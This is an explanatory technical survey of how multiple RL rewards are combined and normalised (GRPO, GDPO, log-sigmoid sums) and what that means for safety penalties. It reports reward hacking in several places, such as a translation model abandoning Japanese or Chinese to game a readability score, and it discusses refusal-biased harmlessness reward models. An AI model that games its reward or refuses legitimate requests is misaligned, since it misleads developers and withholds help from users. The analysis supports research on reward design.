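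Abouelazm and colleagues looked for ways to validate driving rewards and found only Knox and colleagues' checks, which they considered hard to apply by hand. This is fair for the check that looks for loopholes, since a complex task can have many, but the crash-or-idle test needs only a few numbers from a paper. For example, *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists all its weights: 1.5 per unit of distance, 0.5 for speed as a fraction of the maximum, −5 for a collision and +10 for arriving. If the unit is a metre, the car earns back the collision penalty in 3.3 metres. On a 100-metre route, a crash halfway earns at least 75 − 5 = 70 points and a parked car earns nothing, so this reward also fails the test.

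Yang and colleagues use a separate planner, as well as the reward, to prevent collisions. The planner turns the network's output into a path and applies safety constraints that account for the road and moving obstacles. A lenient reward matters less when another part of the system can rule out dangerous actions. The test covers only the reward, so it cannot detect such a safeguard.

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) comes closest to automating the checks. It represents an example reward as a state machine, combines this with a model of the vehicle, and automatically verifies properties of the two together. One property is that other rewards cannot compensate for a loss of safety reward. This tests directly for substitution, whereas Knox and colleagues measured its rate. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Knox and colleagues' two checks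 on a newer set of published driving rewards, so it is unclear whether the share favouring the crash is still as high as seven in nine.

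## Normalising language-model rewards before or after adding them

A hand-written driving reward keeps the same exchange rates throughout training. Common methods for training language models rescale the scores for every prompt. This can shift the exchange rates, depending on whether the software adds the rewards and then standardises the total, or standardises each reward and then adds the results.

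The best known of these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a program or a reward model scores each of them. Standardising the scores within the group gives each answer its *advantage*. Training then makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. If one answer in eight is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct one has an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others has −0.35. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of answers.) GRPO uses the other answers in the group as a baseline, whereas older methods needed a second network to predict how well the model would usually do.

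### Adding first

With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them and standardise the total. The advantage can then be split into one term per reward:

A = w₁·(s₁/s)·z₁ + w₂·(s₂/s)·z₂ + …

Here z₁ is the first reward standardised within the group, s₁ is that reward's standard deviation within the group, and s is the standard deviation of the total. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) derive this form in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. A reward's effective weight is therefore its nominal weight multiplied by its own standard deviation and divided by s, so rewards that vary more get more weight.

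Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express the same effect as a correlation. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second. A reward with a wide spread is not necessarily important or even informative. In one of their experiments, a small network chose among 50 options using three rewards, and the reward with the widest spread was the one with the most random noise. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

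Their translation experiments show this effect in a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which they trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability varied more between answers than accuracy did. Under GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words until it stopped using Japanese at all, and simple English scored 0.99 for readability. In the Chinese version of the task, the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after.

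Ichihara and colleagues then standardised each reward before adding, which cut the non-Chinese share to 5.6%. They also tried unmodified GRPO with a huge readability penalty for any non-Chinese output. This cut the share to 1.2%, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the resulting translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time. Standardising before adding, with the same penalty, raised that preference rate to 74.0%. Most of the damage therefore came from a readability score that rewarded the wrong language, and whether the rewards were standardised before or after adding determined how far the model exploited it.

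Adding rewards before normalising can also give different reward combinations the same advantages. With two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, the totals are (0, 1) if one answer receives neither reward and the other receives one, and (0, 2) if the other receives both. Standardising gives advantages of (−0.71, 0.71) in both cases. With only two answers, any nonzero gap between the totals produces this same pair of advantages.

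### Standardising first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that this throws away useful information. The team, mostly at NVIDIA, published its alternative in January 2026, four months after Ichihara and colleagues had proposed much the same order. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) works in three steps:

1. Standardise each reward separately within the group of answers to a prompt.
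2. Multiply the standardised rewards by their weights and add them.
3. Standardise the sums again over the whole batch, which contains answers to many prompts.

In the example, totals of (0, 1) still give advantages of (−0.71, 0.71) after the second step, but totals of (0, 2) now give (−1.41, 1.41). The third step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. It divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't affect the trade-off between rewards. Some of the team's training runs failed to converge without this step.

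Liu and colleagues count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more. However, their example of GDPO giving non-zero advantages where GRPO gives no signal doesn't work when the rewards have equal weights. In it, three answers earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. GRPO gives no signal because all the totals are 1, and GDPO gives none because the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

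It is also debatable whether more distinctions between answers are always better. In *BalCapRLa*, an Apple study of image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO treats two answers identically if their rewards add up to the same total, which they consider a defect. But if the designer chose the weights carefully, two answers with the same total are equally good, and a method that separates them changes the trade-off the designer chose.

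GDPO standardises each reward within a group of answers before adding them, so how much one reward counts relative to another changes from group to group. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, standardising makes the gap between failing and passing equal to 1 divided by the standard deviation. In a group of eight answers, the gap is 1.87 when four pass and 2.83 when only one passes or only one fails. If one answer is correct and four are short, being correct therefore counts 1.5 times as much as being short, although both rewards have a weight of 1. The ratio is reversed if four are correct and only one is short.

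### The results for tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools in a required format. One reward was 0 or 1 depending on whether the format was correct, and the other scored the calls from −3 to 3. Each model trained for 100 steps, writing four answers per question. The results are averages over five runs.

For mathematics, they trained three models for 500 steps with 16 answers per problem. The models received one reward for a correct result and another for keeping the answer within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows the models' results on AIME, the hardest of the five mathematics tests.

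| Model and measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool-call accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tool-call accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, answers too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
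| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, answers too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, answers too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Liu and colleagues say that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. This is true for length, as GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 combinations of model and mathematics test. But it was more accurate in only 10 of them, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four. Both methods also traded accuracy for shorter answers on AIME, where all three models did worse than before training. GDPO only made this loss smaller.

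The team also tested a popular variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On the 1.5B tool-calling model, it reached an accuracy of 29.3%, close to ordinary GRPO, but none of its outputs had the correct format. Dropping the division doesn't change the relative weight of format and call accuracy within a group, so the failure probably comes from differences in scale between groups. When all four answers in a group make equally good calls and differ only in format, ordinary GRPO rescales that difference to the same spread as in other groups. The variant leaves it at 1 point or less, while rewards in other groups can differ by up to 6 points.

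In the coding experiments, a 7B model was trained on programming problems with two rewards, one for passing tests and one for keeping a passing answer short. A second version added a reward for running without errors. With two rewards, GDPO passed 1 to 3 percentage points more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks. With three, the two methods passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer errors. On the CodeContests benchmark, for example, 2.5% of GDPO's programs failed to run, compared with 3.9% of GRPO's.

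The reward closest to a safety reward in these experiments is the one for code that runs without errors. The others measure correctness, format and length, and a program can check all of these rewards exactly and with little computation. Safety scores for language models usually come from a reward model or another judge that makes mistakes, and serious violations can be very rare, so applying the results to safety is an inference.

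Later studies mostly agree that standardising each reward before adding them helps, but several found that it was not enough by itself. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report accuracy 2% higher on average with this method than with GRPO. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models without reference answers, rewarding them for agreeing with their own other answers and for being confident. When the rewards were added first, the confidence reward influenced the training updates about ten times as much as the agreement reward. Standardising each reward first corrected that, but training still broke down after about 240 steps until they added another safeguard.

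Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, rewarded a model for accuracy and speed. Standardising the rewards separately before adding them gave fewer tied advantages and steadier training, but they still needed an extra loss term to stop the model from drifting towards fast, wrong answers. In October 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues objected in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* that GDPO spreads each reward's advantage evenly over a whole answer, even if the reward depends on only a few words of it. Their method assigns the advantage to the relevant words, and in their tests it learned faster and scored higher than the methods they compared it with.

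### Why a smaller weight often changed little

In the mathematics experiments, models learned to keep answers short within about 100 training steps, and their accuracy dropped as they did. Keeping answers short is much easier to learn than mathematics. A developer who cares more about correct answers would naturally reduce the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tested whether this works by training the 7B model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 while keeping the correctness weight at 1.

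They then added a gate, so that an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. Each cell of the table gives AIME accuracy, followed by the share of answers that were too long.

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO with gate | GDPO with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
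| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the weight on length made almost no difference to length. Even at a quarter of the original weight, the model behaved much as it had at the full weight, with fewer than 5% of answers too long, compared with 85.6% before training, and accuracy still below its starting value of 55.4%.

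A likely reason is that a weight only matters when two rewards conflict within the same group. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, correctness gives no signal, and an answer can only gain an advantage by being short. When the rewards are added before normalising, the weight on length cancels out in such a group, because it multiplies both the differences in score and the standard deviation that divides them. A weight of 0.25 then gives exactly the same advantages as a weight of 1. GDPO keeps the smaller weight, but no other reward offsets the length reward in that group, so the model still learns to be short. Hu and colleagues describe the same problem with their speed reward, and they discard any prompt for which every answer is wrong.

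The gate removes this incentive, because a wrong answer gets nothing for being short. A correct answer within the limit gets both rewards, and a correct but long one gets only the reward for correctness. With the gate and GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose above its starting value. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of a point or two means little. But the average over all five mathematics tests also rose, from 68.8% to 70.4% with both weights at 1.

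With this gain, the share of AIME answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, so the gated model is better only for someone who values correctness enough to accept that increase. Liu and colleagues also say that the effects of the weights became more predictable with the gate. This is true of GRPO, where each cut in the weight allowed more overlong answers, but with GDPO on AIME, nearly all the change came with the first cut, from 1 to 0.75.

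Girgis and colleagues found the same weakness when they used GDPO as a baseline on school mathematics problems. A 7B model trained with GDPO gave answers that averaged 127 tokens, and 76.8% were correct. With their own method, which treats correctness as a target to reach and then rewards shortness, answers averaged 257 tokens and 88.7% were correct. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, but the direction of the error is consistent with what Liu and colleagues had themselves reported.

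Liu and colleagues recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one. In their experiments the harder reward, correctness, was also the more important one. Safety, however, can be more important than helpfulness and still easier to learn, because a chatbot can avoid nearly all harmful answers by refusing every request. Following the recommendation literally would then reward safety only in helpful answers, so a harmless refusal would earn no more than an answer that is both harmful and unhelpful. A designer who puts safety first should instead reward helpfulness only in safe answers.

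### What becomes of a large penalty

Developers who think a violation is very serious often give it a very large penalty. Standardising removes the size of that penalty. Suppose that one of eight answers breaks a safety rule and gets −P, while the other seven get 0. The mean is −P/8, the violator is 7P/8 below it, and the standard deviation is P/√8. The violator's standardised safety score is

−(7P/8) / (P/√8) = −7/√8 = −2.47

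The penalty P cancels, so the score is −2.47 whether P is 1 or 1,000. A rude remark in response to one prompt and instructions for a weapon in response to another get the same score if each is the only violation in its group.

How much this matters depends on the order of the operations. Suppose the violator is also the only one of the eight to complete its task, which earns it 1 point, and both weights are 1.

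| Penalty for the violation | Violator's advantage, adding first | Violator's advantage, standardising first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −2.47 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −2.47 | 0 |

If the rewards are added before standardising, the size of the penalty decides whether training encourages or discourages the violation. Standardising each reward first removes the effect of the penalty's size, and the rare success exactly offsets the rare violation. If a second answer also commits the violation but fails at the task, the standardised safety score of each violating answer shrinks to −1.62. The successful one then has an advantage of +0.85, so training makes it more likely. Adding first with a penalty of 10 would have given the same answer an advantage of −1.50.

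A designer can still make safety count for more under GDPO by raising the safety weight. In the last example, any weight above 1.53 makes the successful violator's advantage negative. But the same weight applies to every violation, so raising it cannot make the weapon instructions count for more than the rude remark.

Standardisation preserves relative severity within a group, but a severe violation can hide smaller harms. Suppose one answer has a penalty of 1,000, another has a penalty of 1 and the other six have none. The answer with the penalty of 1 gets a standardised safety score of +0.351 and the harmless answers get +0.354, so training would treat the minor violation as practically harmless.

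If none of the eight answers breaks the rule, or all of them do, their safety scores are equal and the safety term is zero. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, about 92% of groups contain no violations, and performance alone determines the advantages in those groups. Standardising also prevents a large penalty from making up for the rarity of violations.

Continuous safety scores have the opposite problem. A reward model might give seven harmless answers 0.991 and an eighth, equally harmless one 0.990. Standardising gives the eighth answer a score of −2.47, even though the difference of 0.001 may be pure noise. Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which Chen and colleagues describe as protection against near-zero spread, but it helps only when the spread is about as small as the constant.

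Ichihara and colleagues tested a way to avoid most of these problems. They measured the mean and standard deviation of each reward once, on older data, and used those fixed values throughout training. This was almost as effective as standardising within each group at preventing the model from exploiting readability, which suggested to them that a reasonable scale matters more than constant rescaling. With a fixed scale, a violation ten times as severe would still carry ten times the penalty. However, the fixed values may not suit new data, and they report that such a mismatch made learning unstable. They also warn that their equal weights can be a problem when one objective has priority, and give safety and style as an example.

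### Keeping the ratios on purpose

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, compute a separate advantage for each reward component, as GDPO does, but they don't standardise each one separately. They argue that doing so would erase the relative scale of the components, which is the effect Liu and colleagues want. Instead, they subtract each component's mean and divide all the components by one shared number, chosen so that the sum has a standard deviation of 1. The advantages then add up to what adding the rewards first would give, and the exchange rates stay as the designer set them.

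The method keeps the components separate to deal with conflicts directly. If an update that improves task performance conflicts with one that reduces, say, joint strain, the method removes the conflicting part of the second update. The task always takes priority, so a safety designer would have to reverse the order. Across 13 simulated robot tasks, the method improved on ordinary training by 4.6% on average. The comparison doesn't show which normalisation is better, because the ordinary training also kept the ratios.

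The disagreement seems to stem from differences in how the rewards' scales were set. If engineers chose the size of a penalty relative to the other rewards, as in robotics or the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues studied, the ratio reflects their judgement, and standardising each reward separately discards it. The scale of a reward model's score, however, is often an accident of training, in which case its ratio to other scores is not worth preserving.

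Girgis and colleagues came closest to testing how the two orders affect safety. In a small simulated world, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running its battery low, and the software adjusted the weights during training to keep each kind of violation at or below 1%. Adding the rewards before standardising them was safer in this case. Violations fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, because the effective weights on safety were much larger than the nominal ones. Standardising first followed the nominal weights more closely and let violations rise towards the permitted 1%.

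On a driving benchmark it was the other way round. The researchers started with a model that had learned from human driving and trained it further on a fixed weighted sum. The components were avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and an average that included progress and comfort. They tried equal weights of 0.25, and then tuned weights that gave 0.8 to the drivable area, 0.1 to collisions and 0.05 to each of the other two. These are the results on real scenes:

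| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Adding first, equal weights | 89.1% | 62.5% | 0.968 |
| Standardising first, equal weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Adding first, tuned weights | 88.7% | 64.3% | 0.967 |
| Standardising first, tuned weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 |

The tuned weights had a clear effect on the driving when the rewards were standardised before being added, but hardly any when they were added first. This supports the claim that standardising first makes nominal weights more meaningful. All four versions made more progress than the model they started from, but they also had more collisions and left the drivable area more often, even when 95% of the weight was on the three safety components. One reason may be that most groups of sampled drives contain no collision,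 so collisions give no signal in those groups, while progress does.

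## Adding helpfulness and harmlessness so that both must be good

Standardising scores within a group of answers discards how far apart the scores were. In the most common kind of reward model, that distance has a definite meaning. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used it to design a sum in which an answer scores well only if it is good on every component.

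*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why someone might want answers to be both helpful and harmless. A user asks a chatbot for help to lower their taxes. Suggesting tax evasion is helpful but harmful, while suggesting a move to a country with lower taxes is harmless but unrealistic for most people. A weighted sum can give either answer a high total if it scores high enough on one of the two objectives.

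### What a Bradley-Terry score measures

To train a reward model, developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The model learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9 and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the scores as unbounded, and no finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1.

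Only the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 100 to every answer's score doesn't change these gaps, so the new scores fit the human judgements equally well. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself and can't be compared with a score on another prompt.

The arbitrary zero doesn't matter in a plain sum of two such scores, because it shifts the total of every answer to the prompt equally. The lack of an upper bound is a bigger problem. Raising an answer's chance of beating some other answer on helpfulness from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 points to its score, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. With equal weights, either gain offsets a fall from 0.5 to 0.09 in its chance of winning on harmlessness.

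The points also measure how much the judges agree, rather than how much the difference matters. If nearly everyone slightly prefers a tidier layout, the tidier response scores much higher. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a wider model that divides the gap in quality by a measure of noise. If people judge harm less consistently than helpfulness, a point of harmlessness represents a larger difference in quality than a point of helpfulness. Equal weights then unintentionally undervalue harmlessness.

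### From a score to a probability

Wang and colleagues want the trained model to answer as the starting model would, but only with good answers. Each answer's new probability is then its old probability multiplied by its chance of being good, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Standard training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is γ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. For a reward u, the best possible policy has a known formula:

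new probability ∝ old probability × e^(u/γ)

With γ = 1, this matches the goal if e^u equals the chance that the answer is good. The reward should therefore be u = log P(good).

The researchers call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), so

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Subtracting r_ref removes the arbitrary constant, because it shifts both scores equally. If the answer has to be good on two properties and the judgements are independent, the probability of both is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum:

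log P(good on both) = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref)

Adding the transformed scores therefore works as a logical AND, and a smaller γ makes it stricter. With γ = 0.1, training multiplies an answer's original probability by the tenth power of its chance of being good, which is the chance that ten independent judges would all approve of it.

### A balanced answer and a lopsided one

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers. Each probability in the table is the chance of beating the reference on that property.

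| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | Sum of raw scores | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 | 0.45 |

The two answers have the same raw total, so training on it would favour neither. With γ = 1, training on the transformed sum multiplies the ratio of the balanced answer's probability to the lopsided one's by 1.8. With γ = 0.1, near the top of the range the team used for the transformed sum, the factor is nearly 400.

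The transformation limits how much a gain on one objective can offset a loss on the other. The logarithm of a probability cannot exceed 0, and an answer level with its reference already gets log 0.5, or −0.69. Going beyond the reference on helpfulness can therefore add at most 0.69, however high the raw score climbs. For an answer that starts level with both references, even perfect helpfulness can offset a fall in harmlessness only down to a probability of 0.25, which is 1.1 raw points below the reference. Losses have no limit, because far below the reference the curve is almost a straight line and each raw point lost lowers the reward by nearly a full point.

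However, gains are capped only above the reference. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request. A refusal might beat the helpfulness reference with probability 0.001 and the harmlessness reference with probability 0.5. An answer that complies might have these probabilities reversed. Both have a 0.0005 chance of being good on both properties, so they get the same reward, although most designers would want the safe refusal to get a higher one.

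The penalty depends only on what share of judges would consider the answer more harmful than the reference. As with standardised scores, it doesn't reflect how severe the harm is.

### Whether the judgements are independent

The sum is the probability that an answer is both helpful and harmless only if the two judgements are independent for any given prompt and answer. This assumption concerns one answer at a time, so helpful answers may still be more harmful on average.

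The independence assumption may fail. If someone asks how to open a locked door, a judge who pictures a tenant without keys may find clear instructions both helpful and harmless, while one who pictures a burglar may be reluctant to call them either. The two judgements are then positively correlated, and the product of their probabilities understates the chance that the instructions are judged both helpful and harmless.

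The error in the product is limited. If the two probabilities are a and b, the chance that both are good is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b. That range is 0.80 to 0.90 for the balanced answer in the table and 0.44 to 0.45 for the lopsided one, so the balanced answer scores higher however the judgements are related.

The independence assumption matters more for middling answers. An answer with a probability of 0.6 on each property has a product of 0.36, but the true chance that it has both could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. An answer with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40 has a product of 0.38, and its true chance is between 0.35 and 0.40. The formula scores the second answer slightly higher, but if judges who approve of an answer on one property tend to approve of it on the other, they could prefer the first by a wide margin. Overlapping properties cause a similar error.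 If "factual" and "not misleading" are in practice one judgement with a probability of 0.7, multiplying them counts the same fault twice and gives 0.49.

Wang and colleagues did not test the assumption, and they could not have settled it with their data. They used public comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, in which people judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness.

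A more basic doubt is whether a harmlessness score measures only harmlessness. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on the same data, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. On one set of questions that a chatbot should answer, the harmlessness models preferred answering over refusing only 5.8% of the time. In an easy test of ordinary instruction-following, they picked the better answer in 17.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A sum that requires high scores from such a model would penalise useful answers to innocent questions. Larger models may do better than these small ones, but Wang and colleagues also used small models.

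### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness from T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. They used half of the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons for one and half of the 42,000 harmlessness comparisons for the other. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model that they had first trained on the preferred answers in the helpfulness data.

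They compared the transformed sum with an ordinary weighted sum of the raw scores, trying weights on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best. Each sum was used in two ways:

- In *best-of-k*, the starting model writes k answers and the one with the highest total is kept. The researchers tried values of k up to 191. Nothing is trained, so this tests the formula without the complications of training.
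- In reinforcement learning, they trained the policy for 20,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO, and varied the penalty for drifting from the starting model. All the prompts came from the helpfulness data.

An answer counted as a win if it scored higher than the starting model's median answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores came from a larger reward model, T5-XXL, which was trained on the same preference data but never used to train the policy.

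The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum, both in best-of-k and at every distance from the starting model in reinforcement learning. Its answers also had closer scores on the two properties, while the weighted sum's answers were often much better on one than on the other. In best-of-k and in policies that had drifted only a little, the researchers attribute the advantage mainly to the AND effect.

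The advantage was much larger in policies that had drifted further, where the weighted sum suffered from *reward hacking*, or raising the score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Adding the raw scores made reward hacking worse than training on one score alone. The policy pushed the harmlessness score very high, even though it had the smaller weight, and then exploited the helpfulness model harder to keep the helpfulness score up. In separate runs on a single reward, policies trained on raw scores started formatting answers as lists or advising users to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer. The transformation greatly reduced both behaviours.

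The test favours the transformed sum because it counts wins by the same "good on both" standard that the formula maximises. A designer who would accept a little more harm for much more help might rate the weighted sum higher. Tuning did not give the transformed sum an advantage, though. The weighted sum used the best of nine weights, while the team chose the transformed sum's reference answers only roughly and thought better ones probably existed. The lack of prompts from the harmlessness data is a more serious gap, because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most on dangerous requests.

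Another experiment tested the two halves of the transformation separately, on helpfulness alone. Centring, which subtracts the reference score, made no difference, since it only shifts the scores for each prompt by a constant. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw score. It amounts to using a reference score of 0 for every prompt, and since that zero is arbitrary, responses to some prompts stop improving too early, while the curve has little effect on others.

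### Reference answers as hidden weights

Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights because they see no clear interpretation for the weights. They acknowledge that the choice of reference plays a similar role. A low reference for one property is easy to beat, so the reward for that property soon levels off and training concentrates on the other.

One more raw point on a property raises log σ(r − r_ref) by about 1 − p, where p is the current chance of beating the reference. A property's effective weight is therefore the chance that the answer falls short of the reference on that property. If an answer is level with both references, each property has an effective weight of 0.5. Raising the helpfulness reference by 1 point increases the effective weight of helpfulness to 0.73, so a point of helpfulness then counts about 1.5 times as much as a point of harmlessness.

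In their tests on a single reward, the researchers used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores as the reference for helpfulness, and variations of "I can't answer that" for harmlessness. For the combined reward, they in effect found the best weights for a weighted sum first, then translated them into references. Equal weights had worked best in best-of-k, so they used the median for both rewards. In reinforcement learning, the best weight on helpfulness was 0.6, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

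If the reference is a stock refusal, an answer must be at least as harmless as saying nothing, whereas if it is the median, the answer only has to be more harmless than what the model usually says. If a dangerous request leads the starting model to write 64 dangerous answers, half of them will still beat the median.

Weights on the transformed scores can be interpreted, despite the researchers' doubts. Doubling the weight on harmlessness squares its probability, which is like requiring two independent judges to approve the answer's harmlessness and one to approve its helpfulness. For the dangerous request above, this would score the refusal well above the answer that complies. A designer could use references to set what is good enough and weights to set which failures matter more, which seems clearer than using references for both.

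### What later tests found

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the transformation on a single reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, with a different policy (Gemma2-2B) and different data. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), averages σ(r − r_ref) over several reference answers, without the logarithm. After one pass through the data, they compared each trained model with the starting model, correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. MT-Bench is a separate test of chat quality.

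| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Standardised score | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 |

The log-sigmoid prevented the collapse of the model trained on raw scores, but it did not stop reward hacking, and the model ended slightly worse on the main measure than it began. Fu and colleagues think a reward should have both an upper and a lower limit, partly because PPO's second network has trouble predicting very large values. The log-sigmoid has only an upper limit. The gap between methods may be smaller with other algorithms and models, since PAR helped less with GRPO, and one of the four models tested showed no obvious hacking even with raw scores.

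The study also supports two of the earlier claims. Sigmoid-like functions worked better with centring, and the probabilities implied by the scores matched actual win rates well until hacking began.

PAR would not work as an AND, though, because adding σ for helpfulness and harmlessness gives the expected number of properties on which an answer is good. An answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 then gets 1.00, the same as one with 0.5 and 0.5. Adding log σ instead separates them, because the first answer has about a 0.01 probability of being good on both properties and the second has 0.25. The logarithm has no lower limit, which may destabilise training but also prevents a good score on one property from making up for a complete failure on the other.

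*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the log-sigmoid paper, replaces the single reference answer with 100 answers per prompt, sampled from the starting model, and uses the share of them that a new answer beats. The team found that the same gap in helpfulness score could mean a large rise in this share on one prompt and a small rise on another. The share doesn't depend on the zero point or scale of the scores. On Anthropic's data, the method gave a better balance between improvement and drift than three earlier methods, but the team trained for helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

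*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses nearly the same quantity, the reward's quantile among the starting model's answers. This lets researchers exactly compute a term in the training formula that they otherwise had to estimate or cancel out. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives one fixed value to every answer below the worst reference answer and another to every answer at or above the best.

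Ranking an answer against sampled answers solves the problem of the arbitrary zero more thoroughly than comparing it with a single reference, but it has two problems for safety. It can turn tiny differences between harmless answers into large ones, as standardising within a group can, whereas σ(r − r_ref) keeps them small. It also gives the same lowest value to every answer worse than the worst sampled one, as clipping does to every answer below its limit.

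### How much depends on the formula

None of these later studies repeated the test of helpfulness and harmlessness together. The nearest evidence is in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026), which compares nine methods of combining rewards, though not the log-sigmoid sum. Lu and Jiang trained small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. With one Qwen2.5 model, eight of the methods made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the model failed to learn with the ninth. With a Qwen3 model, only the plain weighted sum traded one objective for another. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the formula.

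They also derive a rule for when training on a weighted sum of scores worsens one of its components. A small training step improves a component if its score tends to be higher in answers with a higher total, and worsens it if its score tends to be lower in those answers. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a variance of 1, their correlation is −0.7, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The covariance of harmlessness with the total is then 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.7 = −0.02, so training makes the model slightly more harmful even though harmlessness has 40% of the weight.

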